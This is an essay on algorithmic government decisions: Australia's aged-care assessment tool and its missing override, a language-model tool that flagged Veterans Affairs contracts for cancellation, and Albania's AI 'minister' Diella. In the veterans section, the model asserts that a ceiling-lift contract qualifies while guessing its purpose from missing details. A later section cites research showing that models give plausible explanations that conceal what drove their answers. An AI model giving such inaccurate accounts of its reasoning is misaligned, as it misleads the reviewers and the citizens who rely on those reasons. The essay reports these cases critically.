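The government had serious reasons for the change. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told senators that under the old system people with similar clinical needs often got very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25, 20 to 25 per cent of approvals were for the highest level of funding, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Recipients had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which he took as evidence that some had received more than they needed.

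The argument is stronger when it includes the people still waiting. Assessors completed 212,549 assessments in the programme's first seven months. If they had used an override to give one person in ten an extra A$10,000 a year, it would have cost about A$213 million a year, enough to support roughly 7,000 other people at home at the average cost of A$30,000. An assessor who sits with a frail man and his exhausted wife naturally wants to help them, but she will never know who would have gone without care as a result.

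Discretion also tends to favour people who are good at asking for help. A retired lawyer with two determined daughters will probably present his needs better than a widower who is embarrassed to admit he has stopped washing. A fixed rule gives both men the same funding if the assessor records the same facts about them.

The evidence for this argument is limited. Approval rates may differ between jurisdictions partly because some have older or sicker applicants. A better test would be to have several assessors judge the same people independently, but Pugh did not cite one. Some recipients may have left money unspent because they had more than they needed, but others may have been unable to find a provider, which is a known problem in remote areas.

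Removing the override also leaves much of the variation between assessors in place. One assessor may record that the bus driver showers independently, and another that he needs supervision. Assessors conduct about 24 per cent of assessments by telephone, so they cannot see how the person moves around their home, and many told the inspector-general that older people understate their difficulties. An assessor who disagrees with the algorithm but may not override it also has a reason to change the answers until the result looks right. The department would struggle to detect such changes, whereas it can count overrides.

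The promise of consistency is attractive in other Australian programmes too. The national disability insurance scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate budgets after an assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*.

### What is known about the results

In June 2026 Pugh told senators that only 0.5 per cent of the people assessed had asked for a review, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. That is a little over 1,000 people. By the earlier hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests and finished 181 of them, and 24 of those (13 per cent) had led to a different decision.

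These figures are less reassuring than they look. People have only 28 days to request a review, and it is hard to challenge a result without knowing how the algorithm reached it. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same Rules, in which case the bus driver could succeed if the assessor had recorded that he had no dementia, but not if she had recorded it correctly and the Rules gave it too little weight. The Nationals say that requests for review rose nearly six-fold in a year, which may reflect worse decisions, more awareness or more assessments.

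Ageing Australia, an industry body, has collected more than 150 examples of results it considers incorrect, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Care providers are not neutral, because they earn more when their clients have more funding. Specialist doctors have less to gain, but the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine raised similar concerns in a letter to ministers in April 2026. The society warned that the tool misses early signs of poor nutrition and does not adequately capture frailty, which the society called the leading predictor of hospitalisation and death in older people. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that an expert who helped design the system is also unhappy with it.

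Some of the harm comes from the wait. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had classed as acceptable. An assessor with the power to change his priority might have moved him up, but only ahead of somebody else, because places are limited. Across the programme, the median time from application to receiving ongoing services was 347 days.

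The inspector-general also questions whether strict limits save money. Residential care costs the government about A$123,000 per person a year, which is A$93,000 more than support at home. She has heard of people whose funding fell so far short of their needs that they saw no alternative to residential care. If refusing ten people an extra A$10,000 each pushes just one of them into residential care a year early, the government saves only A$7,000. Nobody knows how often this happens, but an agency that defends the tool as a way to control costs should find out.

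### Inquiries, a bill and a narrower promise

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation of the tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and an accessible way to seek review. The government set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithms, and in June it began a three-month review of how they set priorities. But The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that this review did not cover the override.

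The inspector-general's submission followed in July. She accepted that the tool was meant to make assessments consistent, but believed it was also a way to ration care and limit spending. Her main objection was that the algorithm sets funding directly from a person's characteristics, rather than from the services they need and what those services cost. The person then has to fit their care to the money. She also called aged care an "outlier", because in programmes such as Medicare, Australia trusts clinicians to decide who needs support. She wanted clinical assessors to be given an override by 31 December 2026.

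On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore it, with the support of the Greens, the conservative opposition and Pocock. The bill would let qualified assessors replace a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. It would not let them correct an overestimate, so overrides could only add to spending. Labor, the governing party, opposed the bill and has a majority in the House of Representatives, which would also have to pass it. The same day, Rae promised his own solution, which would let assessment organisations refer difficult cases to the Secretary, the department's most senior official (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*).

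The Ombudsman published his findings on 26 October, as reported in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations. One concerned explanations, reviews and public access to the rules, and the other concerned a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. He wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box".

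A year earlier, an official had used the same phrase to make the opposite point. In an email about the Robodebt recommendations, sent less than two weeks before the launch, the official told colleagues that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both the official and the Ombudsman were right, because the equations were simple enough for experts to check but the department had not published them. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, 20 days before the Ombudsman's report, and he could not yet tell whether outsiders would be able to reproduce the algorithm's results.

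The Ombudsman did not test whether those results were clinically correct, so the rate of error is still unknown. He still recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against an older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to Rae's narrower route for complex cases.

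A Senate committee went further in an interim report in November, recommending that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee wanted the law changed immediately. The government still plans to open its route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

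### Is everyone owed a judgement on their own facts?

Much of this criticism would be weaker if the department published every equation and gave dementia more weight. The computer scientist Reuben Binns, writing about human judgement in automated decisions, offers an argument that would still apply after these changes. He calls it individual justice, the idea that decision-makers should assess each case on its own merits rather than by generalising from other cases.

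Suppose the bus driver's wife tells the assessor that she is about to have a hip operation and won't be able to look after him for two months. The assessor can type this into a free-text box, but the algorithm doesn't use it. Adding a question about carers' operations wouldn't help a family whose son does all the lifting and is about to move abroad, or a family with a problem nobody has thought of. The designers must choose in advance which facts count, and no finite list is guaranteed to include the one that matters most for a particular person.

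This argument does not depend on assessors being more accurate than the algorithm on average. The bail studies found that overrides can make decisions less accurate, and the same may be true in aged care. The bus driver could still reasonably complain that he has told the government something important about his life and nobody with any power over his funding has considered it.

Defenders of the fixed rule answer that assessors with discretion treat like cases differently. Two men may have the same dementia and wives waiting for the same operation, but one assessor raises the funding and the other does not. Or one wife may mention her operation while the other doesn't think to. The Dutch grants official who saw a student arrive by car also considered the facts of an individual case, and he used them badly. Someone who loses out in this way is also treated unjustly, and is less likely to find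 out than someone who loses out under the fixed rule.

But the fixed rule has a similar weakness, because it guarantees consistency only across the facts it uses. It gives the same result to a man whose wife is fit and to one whose wife will soon be in hospital for an operation, because their recorded answers match. Most people would say the operation is relevant, and if it is, the rule treats two different cases as if they were the same.

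Consistency matters more than individual judgement for common needs that assessors can record reliably, such as whether someone can climb stairs, but less when the form has no place for an important fact. A system can allow for both by applying the rule to most people and giving someone the authority to make exceptions. Individual justice requires someone with that authority to hear the relevant facts, but this need not be the assessor who carried out the interview.

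### Three ways to restore a human decision

| Arrangement | Who can change the result | Who answers for an individual result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule since November 2025 | Nobody, unless an entry is wrong | The delegate on paper, but in practice nobody |
| Free override | Assessor or delegate | Assessor or delegate |
| Override with written reasons | Assessor or delegate | Assessor or delegate, on the record; the department for faults the reasons reveal |
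| Escalation | A separate reviewer in the department | The department |

Letting assessors overrule the algorithm freely is the quickest remedy. The assessor already knows about the hip operation and could raise the bus driver's funding the same afternoon. If she refused, his wife could ask her why. But the variation that worried the government would probably return. Assessors would also be under pressure to be generous, because hardly anyone will notice if an assessor raises the man's funding unnecessarily, but she may have to explain herself if she leaves a low result in place and he is later badly burned in the shower.

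Written reasons for overrides would make assessors easier to hold to account and could also improve the algorithm. If 400 assessors write in one month that the tool did not account for a dementia patient's need for supervision, the rule is probably at fault, and the department would have to explain why it had not fixed it. The software already prompts for a reason, so this would need a change in the law more than new technology. Assessors might paste in stock phrases, much as Kentucky judges could satisfy their state's requirement with a couple of words. To guard against this, the department could have a second assessor judge a random sample of overridden cases without seeing the first assessor's conclusion. This would also provide evidence, which the debate has lacked, of how much assessors' judgments vary.

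Escalation does more for consistency, because a small team could apply a common standard to cases from the whole country. It would also shift responsibility to the department, which would answer for individual results as well as for the rule. But the reviewer would not have met the bus driver, and his wife might have had her operation before anyone read the file. The department might also receive too many cases. If assessors had referred one in twenty of the first 212,549 assessments, it would have received more than 10,000, and it had finished only 181 reviews when officials appeared before the Senate inquiry. It could cope only by hiring many more reviewers or by defining "exceptional" very narrowly.

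An override with written reasons and random checks seems the best of these for most cases, with escalation for large increases in funding. Unlike the override in the Senate's bill, it should let assessors lower funding as well as raise it, because the budget is fixed and overestimating one person's needs leaves less for the people still waiting.

A further weakness of the route planned for January 2027 is that, as Rae described it in July, assessment organisations would refer cases to the Secretary. An assessor who thought the bus driver's result was wrong would therefore depend on her employer to challenge the department's algorithm, and the department pays her employer and monitors its use of overrides.

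## Language models in government, from veterans' contracts to Albania's AI minister

An Australian assessor can note on the aged-care form that a man's wife is about to have an operation, but the algorithm does not use the note. A large language model could use it. Such models take in and produce ordinary text, so they can handle facts that the form's designers did not anticipate.

An agency can also use a language model without first agreeing on a formula. The designers of the British liver score had to choose how many years of survival to count, and critics could later object to their choice of five. An official with a language model can write "cancel whatever is not essential" and let the model apply the word. Critics then have no number to object to, and the officials may never have discussed what they meant by "essential".

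A language model can also produce an explanation on request. Eric Loomis could not learn how COMPAS combined the facts in his file, and nobody would tell Sarah Meredith why she ranked where she did on the liver list. A language model would generate a clear, polite explanation for either of them within seconds, but it might have little to do with how the result was reached.

### Sorting 76,000 contracts

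In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to former members of the armed forces, had about 76,000 contracts. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code that officials used to look for cuts there and interviewed the man who wrote it.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. He started on 17 March and finished a first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code.

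The tool ran each contract through an older OpenAI model twice. On the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. On the second, it judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. In his prompt, the written instructions to the model, he told it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to label as munchable diversity programmes, various "soft services" and work that the department's own staff could easily do. The prompt included almost nothing about how the department worked or which contracts federal law required. Lavingia also told the model to consider whether prices were reasonable, but gave it no normal prices for comparison.

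On both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, which usually contain little more than a summary. ProPublica notes that other OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use a model the department had already paid for.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had picked an irrelevant number off the page. The correct values were available in public databases, so there was no need to use a language model to find them.

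It marked more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation. Over 500 of these were for work that staff could supposedly take on, though the department had a hiring freeze and aimed to cut around 80,000 jobs. One contract, labelled "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", provided internet service. Another paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The model recorded every detail of the lift contract as "not found", but its output still stated that the contract met the criteria, citing no evidence of clinical support and "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". Such an explanation could keep a reviewer from noticing that the details were missing and that the model had guessed the contract's purpose.

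The prompt also contained clarifications that Lavingia and his colleagues had added after earlier runs. ProPublica found that whenever these dealt with past errors, the model had marked too few contracts. Lavingia thought some of the clarifications came from a colleague's complaint that the tool was not "being aggressive enough". People had therefore pushed the model towards more cancellations, but the explanations it generated for cancelling particular contracts did not mention this.

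### Who cancelled them?

Lavingia said that the department terminated no contract "without human review". He gave its employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and they corrected the errors in the values. He also said he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, likewise said that subject experts, contracting officials and senior staff all reviewed the decisions.

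If they are right, people made the decisions and the model only suggested where to look. But many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who had made the final decision on a contract. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that the cost-cutters wanted to end, and one internal email limited their defense to 255 characters. A reviewer working through the model's list under similar conditions would have had little chance of discovering what the ceiling lifts were for.

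Lavingia argued that nobody could review so many contracts by hand in 30 days. At an hour per contract, however, the work would have taken 475 people about a month. The department employed nearly 500,000, some of whom were already responsible for the contracts and knew what they were for. The deadline made a manual review difficult, but the department could have attempted one.

The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. Democrats on the Senate committee that oversees it counted 655, ProPublica reported, and lawmakers complained that the department's lists were incomplete and full of errors. "The simplest thing is to send us a list," said Angus King, an independent senator. ProPublica matched at least two dozen cancellations to contracts that the model had marked, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. Reviewers might have cut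 the same contracts without the model, and only the department's records could show whether they would have.

Lavingia was more open than the department. He published a version of his code in late March, with Musk's approval by his account, and experts used it to show what was wrong with the instructions. But publishing a prompt reveals less than publishing a formula. An accountant could have calculated from Robodebt's rules how they would affect a seasonal worker, whereas someone who reads "directly supporting patient care" has to run the model to find out how it will classify ceiling lifts. Some contractors also wrote to Lavingia to ask how to avoid cancellation. The cost-cutting body dismissed him after he gave a magazine interview about his work, and the department declined to say whether it would keep using the tool.

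### A minister that nobody can bribe

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement, the purchase of goods and services from private companies. He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Brussels Signal (2025) reported that he planned to transfer the choice of winning bidders from ministries to AI "step-by-step".

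Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. Pérez (2026) writes in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Albania's National Agency for the Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By the time it was promoted, it had helped issue 36,600 digital documents. Fortune (2025) reported that a week after the announcement, Rama played parliament a three-minute video in which an avatar in traditional dress promised to embody values such as accountability "as strictly as every human colleague, maybe even more". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes.

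Diella is not known to have awarded any tenders. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had a real part in decisions, and the Albanian technology specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot". In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Rama continued to promote it abroad, telling the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

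Diella is not legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and the list of ministers the president approved did not include Diella. A presidential decree instead gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The opposition Democratic Party called the decree a serious violation of the constitution and said it would take the matter to the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*.

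The decree makes the prime minister responsible for how Diella functions, whereas Australian senators could not get a name when they asked who had removed the override in aged care. It is less clear who would explain an individual award. A company that loses a tender to supply hospital beds can ask the ministry for its reasons if the ministry chose the winner. If Diella chose, the prime minister is responsible for the system but is unlikely to have read the bids.

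The only dispute over Diella known to have reached a court is an ordinary lawsuit against the government. The actor Anila Bisha, who is suing, alleges that officials used her face and voice for the avatar without her consent, Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. The government denies misusing her likeness.

### Impartiality by removing the person

Jakes, in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, quotes a video in which the avatar's script includes the line "I have no ambitions or personal interests". This is Rama's central argument, and it deserves to be taken seriously in a country where corruption has been a leading political issue since the fall of communism. Bribing an official is pointless if no official can deliver the contract. Auditors can also test a machine in a way they cannot test a human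 panel, by submitting the same bids again with the companies' names swapped and seeing whether the ranking changes. Voters who expect their officials to be corrupt may well prefer such a machine.

But someone still has to decide what a good bid is. Suppose one company offers the hospital beds cheaply and scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, while a second scores 70 for price and 85 for quality.

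| Weight on price | Cheaper bid | Better-quality bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 85 = 76 | Cheaper bid |
| 50% | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 | 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 85 = 77.5 | Better-quality bid |

An official who knows roughly what each company will offer can choose the winner by shifting the weight between price and quality by ten points, and a machine that cannot be bribed will still apply the weight it is given. Honest people also disagree about how to balance price and quality. Rivals can at least see when the weight in a formula has changed, but they may not notice if an official adds a sentence to a language model's prompt about "experience of local conditions" that describes one bidder.

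In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril argues that using AI to choose winning bidders could make corruption easier. Officials who collude with bidders now risk having the decision traced to them. If a system that nobody can audit picked the winner, a corrupt official could alter its code or training data without leaving a trace. Kayser-Bril does not accuse Rama of planning this, but according to Fortune, opposition lawmakers believe that Diella is a way for the government to hide corruption. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, which would answer much of the objection if auditors could see every version of its instructions as well as the results.

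Prosecutors accuse the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had charged both officials but not indicted them, and that the tenders did not include Diella's own development. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reported that the two officials were under house arrest. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reported that on 26 August police arrested a businessman accused of leading the group.

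The alleged method is a problem for Rama's argument even if Diella was never involved. Tirana Times reports that, according to prosecutors, the group used violence and intimidation to make rival companies withdraw their appeals, so that its chosen companies won even where an appeal might have changed the ranking. A machine that ranked every bid fairly would not have stopped this, because the threats were aimed at the bidders. The rival companies needed someone to hear appeals and protect whoever brought them. The case also concerns the people who had access to Diella, and removing officials from the evaluation panel gives more power to whoever maintains the software.

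### The testimony gap

If Diella did rank the bids, it would presumably also generate reasons, for instance that the hospital-bed company lacks relevant experience. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that such a statement cannot by itself justify rejecting the company.

The argument begins with the common view that machines cannot be morally responsible. It adds the American philosopher Robert Brandom's claim that to assert something is to take on a commitment. An official who states that a company lacks experience must be ready to give evidence, to accept what follows from the statement and to take criticism if it is false. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who cannot do this. The child walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire, but does not try to leave because he doesn't understand what his words imply. On this view a machine cannot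 assert anything either, since nobody can hold it to a commitment. Its outputs are therefore not testimony, and somebody must supply the missing commitment before they can justify a belief or an action.

Another of Brandom's examples is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" when it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can conclude that something red is nearby, much as she could from a light sensor. But she is relying on what people know about the parrot, and she can't blame the parrot if it is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawk. They become usable as justifications when a person "vouches" for them, accepting the duty to defend them. People rarely notice this because a manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for the outputs already.

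Sparrow and Flenady take from the philosopher John McDowell a distinction between an excuse and a justification. Someone who vouches for a machine and, when challenged, replies only that "the machine said so" has offered an excuse. It is also unfair to make someone vouch for outputs she had no means of checking. In the veterans' review, Lavingia expressly declined to vouch for his tool, and the department vouched for its own decisions without defending the model's reasons. On Sparrow and Flenady's account, the sentence about the ceiling lifts gave the reviewers no reason to cancel anything, because nobody vouched for it.

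An obvious objection to their argument is that a high thermometer reading is an excellent reason to take a child to the doctor, even though nobody can hold a thermometer responsible. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that the reading counts as evidence only because people know that thermometers work and are willing to vouch for them. But they accept that an AI system with a long record of being right can provide evidence in the same way. It may be enough that a person of recognised good judgement has watched the system perform reliably over time, even if she can't explain how it works.

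They also remark that ChatGPT cannot stop at a red light, which suggests that it may lack the concept of red. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so an inability to act is a weak reason to distinguish machines from people. A stronger reason is that a car cannot answer for failing to stop. That is enough for public decisions, whichever theory of concepts is right, because a company that disputes its rejection needs someone who will defend the decision or change it.

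### What a machine-written reason can do

Political philosophers have reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Seth Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if the community subject to it can determine that those who hold it are using it properly. Those who hold power must therefore be able to explain their decisions, and the computer systems they use, to the whole community. Kate Vredenburgh focuses more on individuals, who she argues need to know a powerful institution's rules and reasons to plan, correct mistakes and argue for their own interests, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Some legal systems also grant a right to an explanation, but neither argument depends on the law.

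A machine-written letter might satisfy much of what Vredenburgh asks for. If the hospital-bed company learns from the letter that it lost for lack of experience, it can send evidence of work the evaluators overlooked, or find an experienced partner before the next tender. This assumes that experience really affected the ranking.

A language model's stated reasons can leave out what produced its answer. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Those models are now old, but an agency that relied on a newer one would need evidence that its explanations were better. If a letter tells a company that it lost a contract because it lacked experience, the agency can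 test that reason by adding the experience to the bid and running it again. If the company still loses by the same margin, the letter gave the wrong reason. That is worse than giving no explanation, because the company may spend a year acquiring experience that will make no difference.

Even a true letter would not give the public what Lazar thinks it is owed, because the letter would not explain why experience should count for so much or who decided that it should. Nearly every reason in the veterans' review contained some version of the phrase "direct patient care". A senator could have read all 2,000 without learning why the department ranked direct care so far above the equipment that makes it safe, or that somebody had wanted the tool to be more aggressive. Only people could have supplied those facts and defended them.

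Ministers have long signed letters that civil servants drafted, and readers reasonably treat the contents as the minister's own. An official can adopt a language model's draft in the same way, provided she knows the file well enough to defend the reason it gives under questioning and has the power to change the result. Her signature alone would prove little, as Scott Morrison's signature on the Robodebt briefing showed.

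### Would a more accurate model be enough?

A current model would have handled the veterans' contracts far better. It could have read each one to the end, found the right value and identified what a ceiling lift is for. It might well have done a more careful job than an employee who had only a few hours and 255 characters to work with. This accuracy narrows the testimony gap for factual statements, because an official is entitled to vouch for a model's statements when its record is good. If a model has extracted the values of 10,000 contracts and auditors have found almost no mistakes, she can reasonably defend the next figure without understanding the software.

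The judgement that a contract is dispensable is different. If a model agreed with Lavingia's view of what supports patient care 99 times in 100, it would predict that view very accurately, but the department would still have to explain why a software engineer's view of patient care should decide whether a contract is dispensable. Sparrow and Flenady argue similarly that experts can vouch for the reliability of software that directs police patrols, but if police use it to justify arrests in a community they have long over-policed, the community has to judge the policing as well as the predictions.

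Even accuracy is hard to measure in procurement. The government sees how the winning company performs but never learns how the losers would have done, just as a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Auditors can check whether the machine added up the prices correctly, but seldom whether it chose the best supplier.

As models improve, agencies should also change where they use human judgement. If a model is wrong about one contract in a thousand, a reviewer who reads 2,000 of them has two mistakes to find. Like a bail judge who is used to sound advice, she will probably miss both. Her time would be better spent on complaints from people who know the contracts. For them to complain in time, the agency would have to publish the list and its reasons before it cancels anything. Any nurse who used the ceiling lifts could have explained what they were for if she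 had known the contract might be cancelled.

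## Experiments on who gets blamed and how people behave when they delegate

Danaher suggested that machines might break people's habit of blaming officials for hard choices. Albright thought Kentucky judges released more defendants because a recommendation would take some of the blame if a release went wrong. Both ideas raise the question of whether people blame an official less when an algorithm played a part. Researchers have tested this with short invented stories, called vignettes, and with games played for small sums of money. The tools in these experiments range from simple programs to large language models, and some stories mention only "an algorithm" or "AI".

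### Does a recommendation protect a judge?

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) is the closest test of the idea about judges. The researchers gave American adults a story about a man who has repeatedly driven while drunk. A judge grants him probation, and he later drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The decision and the death were the same for every reader, but the researchers randomly varied what advice, if any, the judge received. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend probation and the judge agrees, or they recommend prison and the judge disagrees. Readers then rated how much they blamed each of those involved, from 1 to 10.

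The 2,765 people in the first study blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by 9 per cent of the scale, or about 0.8 of a point. If the algorithm had given her cover, they should have blamed her less. When she rejected its advice to imprison the man, they blamed her about half a point more than when she decided alone. Chance could easily explain the difference between these two increases, and the difference in blame between advice from an algorithm and advice from a probation officer. In a second study, with 1,423 people, the increases were even smaller, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero.

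The safest conclusion is that the algorithm made little difference. A later review, *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, overstates the results when it cites this work as evidence that people tend to place extra blame on judges who use AI advice.

Readers blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. They seem to have treated blame as something that can grow, not as a fixed amount to divide. If a government blames a "mutant algorithm", the public may therefore agree that the algorithm was bad and still blame the minister just as much.

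Ozer and colleagues also asked readers in the second study whether the judge should have relied more on her own judgement. Readers were more likely to think so when she had followed the algorithm, and those who thought so blamed her more. One reader commented that judges "hold the office". The researchers warn that this part of the analysis is fragile. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, the readers who trusted experts most blamed her about a third more than those who trusted them least.

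These findings do not refute Albright's explanation, because judges act on the blame they expect. But if the public does not blame them less, the explanation requires that judges either overestimate how much a recommendation protects them from blame or care less about ordinary voters than about people such as newspaper editors and rival candidates, whose reactions a national survey does not measure.

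### Two countries, two answers

Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about public organisations whose services had discriminated against someone. They registered the experiment's hypotheses in advance. Participants held the organisation no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had.

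Tao, Wan and Wen (2024) found the opposite in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, a study of 1,098 Chinese citizens. Participants read vignettes about administrative errors. They blamed the authorities less when AI had made the decision or had helped an official to make it, and more when the vignette included information about how deserving the victims were.

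In the Dutch experiment, people also assigned more responsibility to an organisation that had developed the discriminatory algorithm itself than to one that had got it from outside. Suppose two cities use identical software to select benefit claimants for investigation, and it unfairly picks out immigrants. One city wrote the software and can explain every line, while the other bought it from a company that treats its method as a trade secret, as the developer of COMPAS did. The Dutch result suggests that the public would hold the second city less responsible, although its claimants would find it much harder to get an explanation. A public body that wanted to avoid blame would therefore have a reason to buy a tool it could not explain.

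### Why the results disagree

Eight experiments on hiring make the pattern harder to interpret. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated by gender than when a person did.

| Experiment | What goes wrong | Who might be blamed | Effect of involving an algorithm |
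|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | A man on probation kills a pedestrian | A judge | Little or none |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | A public service discriminates | The public organisation | No less responsibility |
| Tao and colleagues | An administrative error | Government authorities | Less blame |
| Bigman and colleagues | Gender discrimination in hiring | A company | Less outrage, and less belief that the company is legally liable |

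National experience is an obvious explanation. Dutch tax officials wrongly pursued thousands of parents for childcare benefit fraud, using an algorithm that treated dual nationality and a "foreign-sounding name" as warning signs, as the journalist Linda Thompson (2024) recounts in *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* People who remember that scandal may be unwilling to accept an algorithm as an excuse.

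There is some evidence that the scandal changed how Dutch officials think. In experiments conducted before it, reported in *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021), Dutch citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the scandal. They suggested that the officials had become more alert to discrimination. But this compares citizens before the scandal with officials after it, and the experiments tested how people use advice, not whom they blame.

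Nationality can't explain everything either. One of Bigman's experiments involved more than 150 technology workers in Norway, which is politically more like the Netherlands than China. Even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than by a person's.

The type of harm may also explain why the findings differ. Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less angry at an algorithm because they think it is less motivated by prejudice. If so, an algorithm should offer more protection from blame when the complaint is discrimination than when it is an ordinary mistake, but the Dutch and Chinese results show the reverse. Outrage and responsibility are different measures, and someone can be less angry with a tax office and still hold it responsible. But this distinction cannot fully reconcile the findings, because participants in the hiring experiments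 were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable.

Other research suggests that the type of harm does not by itself determine whether people blame a machine more or less than a human. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, customers who lose out because of a service mistake hold a robot less responsible than a human employee, but hold the company more responsible. Studies of the same kind of harm can also conflict. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it.

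The wording of the stories is a better explanation, though nobody has tested it across all these experiments. The scripts published by Ozer and colleagues describe the algorithm in the drunk driver story as "designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts" and the probation officer as "experienced". The version in which the judge decides alone does not mention advice, so readers of the other versions learned both that expert help was available and that the judge used or rejected it. This may be why the probation officer's advice had much the same effect as the algorithm's. Readers might have reacted differently to a secret commercial program.

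Across the experiments, blame tends to rise when the story makes the people involved easier to picture. Dutch participants held an organisation more responsible if it had built the algorithm itself. In one of Bigman's experiments, people were more outraged when male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created the hiring algorithm. The information about victims in the Chinese story may have similarly increased blame by making the harm more vivid.

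If this is right, an algorithm protects a public body from blame mainly when people can't see which officials chose it. Researchers could test this by giving people in both countries the same translated story and varying only how much it reveals about those officials. This guess fits most of the results, but none of the experiments was designed to test it.

### Paying people who delegate to a machine

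Some economists prefer to study decisions involving real money, because ratings on a scale have no financial consequences. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people at a German university tried to solve ten visual puzzles in five minutes. Each then chose whether to use their own answers to determine a third person's pay or to delegate the task. Half could delegate to another participant and half to an algorithm, which the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer picked one answer at random, and the third person received extra money only if it was correct.

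That person could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. The table shows the average adjustment in euro cents.

| Outcome | Who could take over | Used own answers | Delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Another person | +202.8 | +209.4 | 6.6 |
| Correct answer | A machine | +237.8 | +270.0 | 32.2 |
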